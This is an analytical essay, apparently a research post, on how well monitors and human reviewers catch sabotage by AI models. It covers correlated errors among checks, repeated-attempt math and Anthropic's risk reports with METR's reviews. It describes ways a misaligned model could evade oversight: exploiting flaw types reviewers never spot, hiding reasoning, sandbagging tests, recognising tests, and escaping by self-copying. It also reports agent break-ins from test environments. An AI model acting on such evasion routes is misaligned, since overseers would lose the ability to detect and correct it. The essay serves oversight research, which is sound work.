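Sabotage harms the company whether or not anyone traces it to a reviewer's failure to report it, so the company would want reviewers to report at a much lower level of suspicion than their own interests favour. The gap is widest when unreported sabotage is rarely discovered, and well-hidden sabotage may never be discovered. The model leaves out that real reviewers also care about safety for its own sake.

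There is little direct evidence from inside AI companies of reviewers withholding what they find. Anthropic says its first account of the break-ins was wrong partly because it wanted to disclose them quickly, which limited its early analysis. That account was also more flattering than the corrected one, but time pressure alone could explain the error, and nothing suggests that staff held back what they knew.

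David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in protest. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that better rules won't be enough without a change in culture. His resignation is a reason to look into whether reviewers keep quiet, but one case can't show how often they do.

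A company can reduce the pressure on reviewers by separating them from the people who want a favourable answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. Both teams worked for the agency, so reviewers may be able to gain some independence while still employed by the company.

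### How well the evidence supports the remedies

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for its four changes as a package, but the researchers did not test them separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor who is paid too little would still skip the measurements. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to please the client who decides whether to rehire them.

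An AI company could easily assign internal reviewers at random, drawing them from several teams so that nobody chooses who checks their work. Assigning outside evaluators at random would require a pool of qualified organisations and someone other than the developer to choose among them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the state regulator in Gujarat helped run the experiment and joined the study team. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

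Some evidence supports second readings. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the engineers had recently re-checked one of their clients, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If a reviewer suppresses five harmful items in a year and second readers re-check a random 20% of all items, they have a 67% chance of re-checking at least one of the five. If they recognise only half of the harmful items they read, the chance of catching the reviewer falls to 41%.

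A second reader needs to be free of the first reader's incentives. The engineers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study, whereas two employees of one AI company may face the same deadline. Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the readers can't settle it by taking a measurement. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about research proposals little more often than chance, so a second reader may disagree with the first even if the first did nothing improper.

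Separate pay removes an obvious reason for leniency, but higher pay alone probably does little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. Paying for accuracy looks more promising. When the Gujarat bonuses began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with other plants. This comparison was not randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time.

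Accuracy bonuses also require a correct answer to check the reviewer's judgement against. Planted test cases can provide one for some kinds of sabotage, but not for whether a model is safe enough to release. For evaluators like METR, money may not be the main constraint. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, but companies can still refuse to give METR access, however much funding it has.

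Protected reporting has the least evidence behind it. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in 2026 asking AI companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Both measures make speaking up safer, so under the model above, reviewers should report weaker suspicions too. Neither measure can help when reviewers have sincerely talked themselves out of a concern, as Moore and colleagues' volunteers apparently did.

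## When the model and the reviewers miss the same things

A developer who doubts one check can add another, such as a second monitor or a second reader. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of harmful items. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, only 4% of harmful items should get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if both miss exactly the same items, 20% still get through.

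A *shared failure* is an error that several checks make on the same item, or that one check makes every time. Checks can have shared failures even if the people who built them never spoke to each other.

### Why harder cases break the multiplication

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

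P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so otherwise the two programs fail together more often than independent programs would.

The same formula applies to checks on an AI system. Suppose half of the harmful items are easy and half are hard, and each check misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each check still misses 20% on average. The variance is 0.04, so two checks both miss 0.04 + 0.04 = 8% of items. The gap widens with more checks:

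| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Real reviewers show differences of this size. In the first code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection unprompted, but only 21% found the unchecked quantity. If the two flaws were equally common, reviewers would miss 57% of them on average. Multiplying that rate across ten reviewers suggests they would all miss a flaw 0.4% of the time, but the true figure would be 4.7%, nearly all of it from the unchecked quantity.

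Shared difficulty has a different effect on a single pass through the chain of checks, because the trusted model and the reviewer both have to succeed. In the example above, both succeed on every easy item and on 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall, while multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 64%. The items that reach the reviewer are mostly easy, so the reviewer does better than usual. If the developer measured h on typical harmful items, c × s × h may therefore be slightly too low for a single item.

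But reviewers will miss more of the harmful items that the trusted model cleared. In the example, all of these items are hard, so a reviewer who audits the cleared pile will miss 40% of them instead of 20%.

Two checks used together can also let fewer flaws through than they would if their errors were independent. If one check misses only flaws in code and the other misses only flaws in data analysis, no flaw gets past both. A developer should therefore look for checks that tend to miss different kinds of flaws, which is harder than finding checks built by different people.

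### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

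They then ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

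About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and every shared fault they had examined occurred at both universities. For example, more than one student programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including all 37 of those. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

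Supporters of the method objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper was fairly cautious. It concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if they failed independently, not that they are useless. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees.

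*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, but with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which ran on 23 models, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

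Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and let each group decide by majority vote:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| No failures at all | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst one | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting among three programs removed the errors that only one of them made, including thousands by the worst program, but it could not remove errors that two of them shared.

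### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Monitors from different companies may share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

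Some of this overlap is expected because one wrong option often looks more plausible than the rest, and people would tend to choose it too. But the overlap affects oversight whatever its cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same ones.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They warn that developers may hand more oversight to AI just as the models' mistakes become more alike. Their evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests.

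Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the opposite trend in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because the stronger models avoided simple errors that weaker ones share. All the models still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest permitted values. The two studies leave it unclear whether models' mistakes generally become more alike as models improve, but neither suggests that the mistakes are close to independent.

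Monitoring is more like judging than like writing code. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The errors of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The researchers also tried other panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

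| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. This is mildly encouraging for developers who use a weaker model to watch a stronger one, because the weaker model is less likely to share the stronger one's mistakes. But small models make many mistakes of their own. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the small models. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the panel that combined small and leading models did best.

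Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

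Comparing models in pairs can hide the worst cases, in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the similarity of each pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, a few of which may have faulty answer keys. If it is right, no method of choosing among the 67 answers could be correct more than 94.8% of the time.

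### Whether people share the models' blind spots

These studies compared models with each other, and none tested whether a monitor and a human reviewer miss the same sabotage. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

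The figure of 0.77 overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge.

Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were biased. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the correlation between human and model biases across subjects was 0.87, which suggests that models had picked up human biases from their training data. But that correlation rests on five subject categories, and the correlation for questions resolved later was −0.28. Neither figure is a sound basis for estimating how often reviewers and monitors fail together.

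Models learn largely from what people write, so flaws that human reviewers seldom mention may be rare in the training data, and models may miss them too. The model and the reviewers may also be given the same misleading material. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted a strong model's claim that its surroundings were simulated, and a reviewer who reads the same explanation could accept it as well. Reviewers who defer to the monitor's verdict will miss the flaws it misses, even those they would have spotted unaided.

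### What happens when the model tries ten times

Shared failures matter most when a model makes repeated attempts. In the running example, the checks catch one harmful item with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If each attempt is independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten is

1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰ = 98.8%

This looks very safe, but it assumes that the monitor is aligned. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is misaligned, and that a misaligned monitor lets every attempt through. The chance of at least one catch is then

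0.95 × 98.8% = 93.9%

More attempts cannot raise this above 95%, because in the remaining 5% of cases the same monitor clears every one of them.

A second limit is that reviewers may all miss the same types of flaw, which the recognition rate doesn't show. An h of 0.5 could mean that a reviewer has an even chance of recognising any flaw, or that reviewers always recognise half of all flaw types and never recognise the other half. In the second case, if the model makes all ten attempts with one type, chosen at random, there is a 50% chance that reviewers will recognise none of the attempts. If they can recognise that type, each attempt is caught with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and at least one of the ten is virtually certain to be caught. The overall chance of catching at least one is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%.

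| Attempts | All errors independent | 5% chance of a misaligned monitor | The same, with all attempts of one flaw type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 95% | 47.5% |

The last two columns match in the first row, so a developer who measures only how often the checks catch single items cannot tell which column applies. Repetition averages out chance errors, such as a reviewer's lapse of attention, but not shared errors.

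The result depends on how the model selects flaw types. The figure for ten attempts would return to 93.9% if the model picked a new type at random for each attempt. A model that could identify the types reviewers never recognise would use only those and never be caught.

A developer can test whether reviewers' errors are random or shared by showing several reviewers the same planted flaws. Suppose ten reviewers each read the same 20 flawed items and catch half of the flaws. If their errors are random, about five reviewers will catch each flaw. If their errors are fully shared, all ten will catch the same ten flaws and miss the other ten. Most real results would fall between these two patterns.

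### Varied models

A second monitor can raise the 95% limit if either monitor can send an item to reviewers without the other's agreement. If each monitor has a 5% chance of being misaligned, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are misaligned is 0.25%, so the limit rises to 99.75%. If the reasons are related, for instance because both monitors were trained on text written by the same strong model, the limit could stay close to 95%.

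The easiest ways to add variety do little to make errors more independent. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Kohli also found that changing the wording barely affected how independent the judges were, and that asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

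Different models can still complement each other. In Litvak's experiment, the AI systems together found 93 of the planted errors, while the best single system found 71.

The main drawback is false alarms. If each of two monitors flags 0.4% of harmless items, together they may flag up to 800 in a batch of 100,000, instead of 400. The five reviewers in the earlier example could read only 600. The developer could require both monitors to flag an item before anyone reads it, but then a single misaligned monitor could keep every harmful item from the reviewers. A majority vote among three or more monitors is a compromise, but it works badly for flaws that most of the monitors miss, because adding similar monitors then makes the wrong verdict more likely.

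### Varied reviewers

People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice what the nine models are worth. This may overstate how independent people are, because the estimate uses the same human answers that defined which answer was correct. The faults shared by students at two universities also suggest that choosing reviewers from separate institutions is not enough to make them independent. A security engineer and a statistician are more likely than two security engineers to find different things difficult.

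Second readings use up the audit budget. Suppose reviewers miss none of the easy harmful items and 40% of the hard ones, as before. A second reading raises the share of harmful items they recognise from 80% to 92%, but a team that could read 600 items once can read only 300 twice. Reading twice is better only if the top 300 contain more than 87% of the harmful items in the top 600. That threshold would be lower if the second reader found different things difficult.

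The developer also has to make sure the readers work independently. If the second reader sees the first one's verdict, or both start from the monitor's summary, they will probably make more of the same errors.

### Random audits

Random audits still give some protection if the monitor is misaligned, but very little when there are few attempts. The 1% sample in the earlier example catches each harmful item with a probability of 0.5%, so it has a 4.9% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts that a misaligned monitor let through. With a 5% chance of misalignment, this adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the 93.9%. Reading 1% of 100,000 items at ten minutes each would also take 167 hours, more than the 100 hours the five reviewers have each week.

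Random audits don't help at all with flaws that no reviewer recognises. Even a team that read every item would miss all of those.

### Looking for shared failures directly

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design, rather than relying on luck to make designs fail differently. An AI developer could similarly give the same planted flaws to every monitor and reviewer and count how often they miss the same ones. If two checks each miss 20% of 300 planted flaws, both should miss about 12 of the same flaws if their misses are independent, and about 24 with the easy and hard items above. The test takes little work for two monitors, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item would need 50 hours.

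The method stops working when the checks rarely miss anything. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates that aircraft require. If two monitors each missed one harmful item in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same item one time in a million. By the rule of three, the developer would have to plant 3 million items and see no joint miss to confirm a rate that low.

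Fixing the failures that such tests reveal may also make the checks more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If a developer trains every monitor on the same planted flaws, the monitors will all improve, but they may increasingly miss the same remaining flaws. Training each monitor on a different set would preserve more variety but give each one fewer examples to learn from.

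## How developers argue that the checks suffice, and what outside reviewers found

Since October 2025, Anthropic has argued in a series of reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on misaligned aims. When it published the first one, the company knew of no comparable document from another leading developer.

These reports include broader versions of both assumptions behind the chain of checks. Anthropic argues that a seriously misaligned Claude model would have revealed its misalignment by now. This is in effect also why Anthropic trusts the older Claude models it uses as monitors. It also argues that its monitors and staff would notice and stop a model that tried to do serious harm.

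### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. They rated the risk that its misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the three general claims behind that rating:

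1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous aims that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two of these claims rest on the model's limited abilities, and only the last is about its aims. Bowman and colleagues did not think these general claims were enough, so they also examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

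Anthropic's claims had changed by February 2026, when it published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and a wider *Risk Report*. It now began with its experience of earlier models and the incentives in training. It then cited its alignment assessment (the tests and audits it runs before a release) and argued that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine it. The model's limited reliability on complex tasks was now one piece of evidence for that last claim.

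Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July. It deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2.

| Report | Main models | Main grounds | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weak at complex tasks and at hiding its reasoning | Very low |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Passed an assessment that it could not undermine | Very low |
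| August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low" because it had become less certain of its August claims, which still imply a very low risk if taken at face value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and thinks Anthropic was right to raise the rating for that reason.

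### The August argument

Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. It is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if both could miss it. For each type,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

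Anthropic then argues that at least one factor is small for every type:

| Type | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

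The formula covers only misalignment that arises by accident and does harm by one of eight listed routes. Anthropic argues separately that its list is sufficient (Claim 7) and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk (Claim 8). Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7, arguing that eight routes a company has thought about and prepared for are not a fair sample of the ones it hasn't.

Claim 1, which is not in the table, matters more than any other. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

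Several later claims depend on Claim 1. Under Claim 3, Anthropic argues that earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment and that the new ones come from similar training. Good behaviour by the earlier models supports this only if they could not have hidden anything worse. The same is true of the alignment assessment, which Anthropic also cites. Claim 4 relies on similar arguments, which are weaker because narrow triggers are easier to miss. Claim 5 depends on the monitors being able to see what a model is doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, and lists that possibility first among the limitations of its argument.

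### From a clean record to a low risk

Much of the August argument infers that there is little to find from the fact that nothing was found. A example with invented numbers shows how far Claim 1 supports that inference.

Among 10,000 models that each have a 5% chance of being severely misaligned, about 500 would be misaligned. If each model also has an independent 10% chance of being able to hide misalignment, about 50 of those 500 could hide it and 450 could not. If testing catches 90% of the 450 and none of the 50, it finds 405 misaligned models and misses 95. The chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned is then 95 in 9,595, or about 1%, down from 5% before testing.

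But 50 of the 95 misaligned models that passed can hide, compared with 50 of the original 500. If monitoring in daily use also prevents 90% of the harm from models that can't hide and none from those that can, it would fail to prevent 19% of the harm from the original 500 but 57% of the harm from the 95 that passed. A developer who multiplied 1% by 19% would estimate the remaining risk at about 0.19%, when the correct figure is 0.57%, three times as high. Testing and monitoring fail on the same models here, so the developer cannot estimate the two factors separately and multiply them.

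Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only, in Claim 6, that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz considers even that too generous, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped Anthropic's attention, which makes it less likely that the company would stop it.

A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody is looking for misbehaviour. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July had gone unnoticed for about three months by the report's cut-off date. Mowshowitz cites this case as evidence against Anthropic's belief that it would notice a model behaving badly. The case is not evidence of covert capabilities, because the models had written out their reasoning for anyone to read. Claim 1 could be entirely true even if the company's files contained misbehaviour that nobody had read.

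The evidence for Claim 1 also comes from tests, and Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also concedes that its models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, which would make it less safe to assume that the models can't exploit the gaps. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to hide.

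Despite these objections, Claim 1 remains a reasonable guess about the models of mid-2026. Poor performance at several separate hiding tasks is better evidence than an absence of incidents, and a model would have to underperform consistently on all of them to give a false impression.

### Many attempts and at least one catch

Anthropic's case for its safeguards is closest to the chain of checks under Claim 5. For harm inside the company that staff could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times, that many of those attempts would be monitored, that someone would detect at least one, and that the company would then prevent the catastrophe.

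| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| The model tries many times | Judgement about what serious sabotage requires |
| Many attempts fall within monitored activity | Measured coverage |
| Someone detects at least one | Tests of the automated monitors, and judgement about the staff |
| Anthropic stops the harm | Judgement |

The firmest numbers are on how much activity the checks cover. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, monitors covered about half of what models read and wrote in agent software, and staff still read about 50 records a week.

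With c = 0.5 and the earlier illustrative rates of s = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the checks would catch a single attempt 20% of the time. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the checks would catch at least one of three attempts 49% of the time and at least one of ten 89% of the time. How strong the safeguards look therefore depends largely on how many attempts sabotage takes, and Anthropic has only its judgement to estimate that number. Uneven coverage and shared failures would lower the figures for repeated attempts.

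Measurements of the monitors have limits. Three days after publishing its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage about attempts to defeat its monitoring of training. The testers had attacked only one key component of the full system. In the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions.

Somebody also has to conclude from what is detected that something is seriously wrong. Mowshowitz points out that staff already see and tolerate milder misbehaviour. An early sabotage attempt might look like more of the same, and seeing it would then change nothing. In that case, h would be low even though Anthropic's staff often noticed odd behaviour.

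The argument from repeated attempts does not apply to irreversible harm. A model trying to copy itself to outside computers needs to succeed only once. Anthropic treats such cases separately and argues that it would probably detect and contain them. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop such an escape, or that an escaped Model 2 would do little damage.

Another exception is a model that does slightly worse work than it could across many safety projects. Anthropic thinks such underperformance is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the company might catch a model doing it. Mowshowitz agrees about deliberate underperformance, at least over time, but not about a model that lacks motivation, which would have no plan for a monitor to find.

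### What METR found

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk each time it has reviewed one, though its reasons have changed.

In October 2025, METR raised three issues that it called significant, though none was serious enough to change the conclusion. First, Opus 4 might not need to write down simple misaligned reasoning, and so might show few signs of it. Second, it might have learned to recognise tests without writing this down, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Third, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR noted that, without precautions, such sabotage could conceivably be within reach of models at the time.

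The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim about the model's training. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several of which concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the first draft could not have discovered this. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

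METR gave little weight to exercises in which auditors found planted flaws, because those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. It advised Anthropic to test its monitors on models trained to misbehave and on incidents that people had already identified.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February report on Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it judged several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

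This is another inference from a clean record. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 came before METR's review, but Anthropic discovered it only months later. METR's statement was about public use and remains correct, but at the time neither METR nor Anthropic knew what had happened in the tests.

METR does not always endorse Anthropic's conclusions. It reviewed the section on automated research in the February *Risk Report* (2026) and found that the report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from such research was very low.

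In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument about misalignment for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Neither the safeguards nor the alignment training would have persuaded them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

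Agreement on these grounds is little evidence that the chain of checks works. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough harm, it stays low whether or not the monitors and reviewers are effective. The risk also has to be reassessed for each stronger model, using the methods that METR doubts.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed in February and March 2026 whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. As part of that work, a METR researcher found that a person could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, according to METR's progress report of June 2026. METR nevertheless concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do this, because the monitors would read their planning and catch them almost immediately. That conclusion, like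 Claim 1, depends on models having to plan in writing.

### What OpenAI publishes, and the figures nobody gives

OpenAI reports coverage of over 99.9%, much higher than Anthropic's was in July 2026. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring, so the two may now be close.

Readers still can't tell which company would be more likely to catch a harmful act. OpenAI's figure covers only coding agents, and its agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The figure also describes what a model monitors, and people read far less. METR has seen confidential information about monitoring at both companies, but its *Frontier Risk Report* does not rank them.

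| Figure | What is public | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | Anthropic: about half in July 2026, nearly all since. OpenAI: over 99.9% for coding agents | Coverage for each kind of activity, and the share that people read |
| Escalation rate (s) | Some monitor tests and the results from known incidents | A rate for subtle sabotage that counts only what reaches a reviewer |
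| Recognition rate (h) | About 50 records read a week at Anthropic | The share of planted harmful records that reviewers recognise |
| Doubt about the monitor (q) | Ratings in words | A probability, with a range |
| Shared failures | Little or nothing | How often monitors and reviewers miss the same planted flaws |

The 50 records a week show how much effort Anthropic puts into review, but not how often the people reading them are right. Calculating what share of activity they cover would require the total number of records.

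Ratings in words leave room for large disagreements. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards work 80% of the time, which leaves a risk of 0.2%. Another might take the same words to mean 10% and 60%, which leaves a risk of 4%. Both could agree with every sentence of the argument while their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 20. A numerical probability would also be a judgement, but others could challenge it and compare it with the one in the next report.

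Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable on balance, and Anthropic had let it read everything left out of the public version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. But redaction can also make the checks look better than they are. Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

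Anthropic could measure a recognition rate with planted records. Publishing the rate would be unlikely to help a competitor build a better model. It could help a misaligned model if Anthropic also published which flaws its reviewers miss, but a single percentage would reveal very little.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that calls for outsiders to verify and audit AI companies are premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An example of such a claim would be "Our reviewers recognised 70 of 100 planted records", which an evaluator with access to the records could check.
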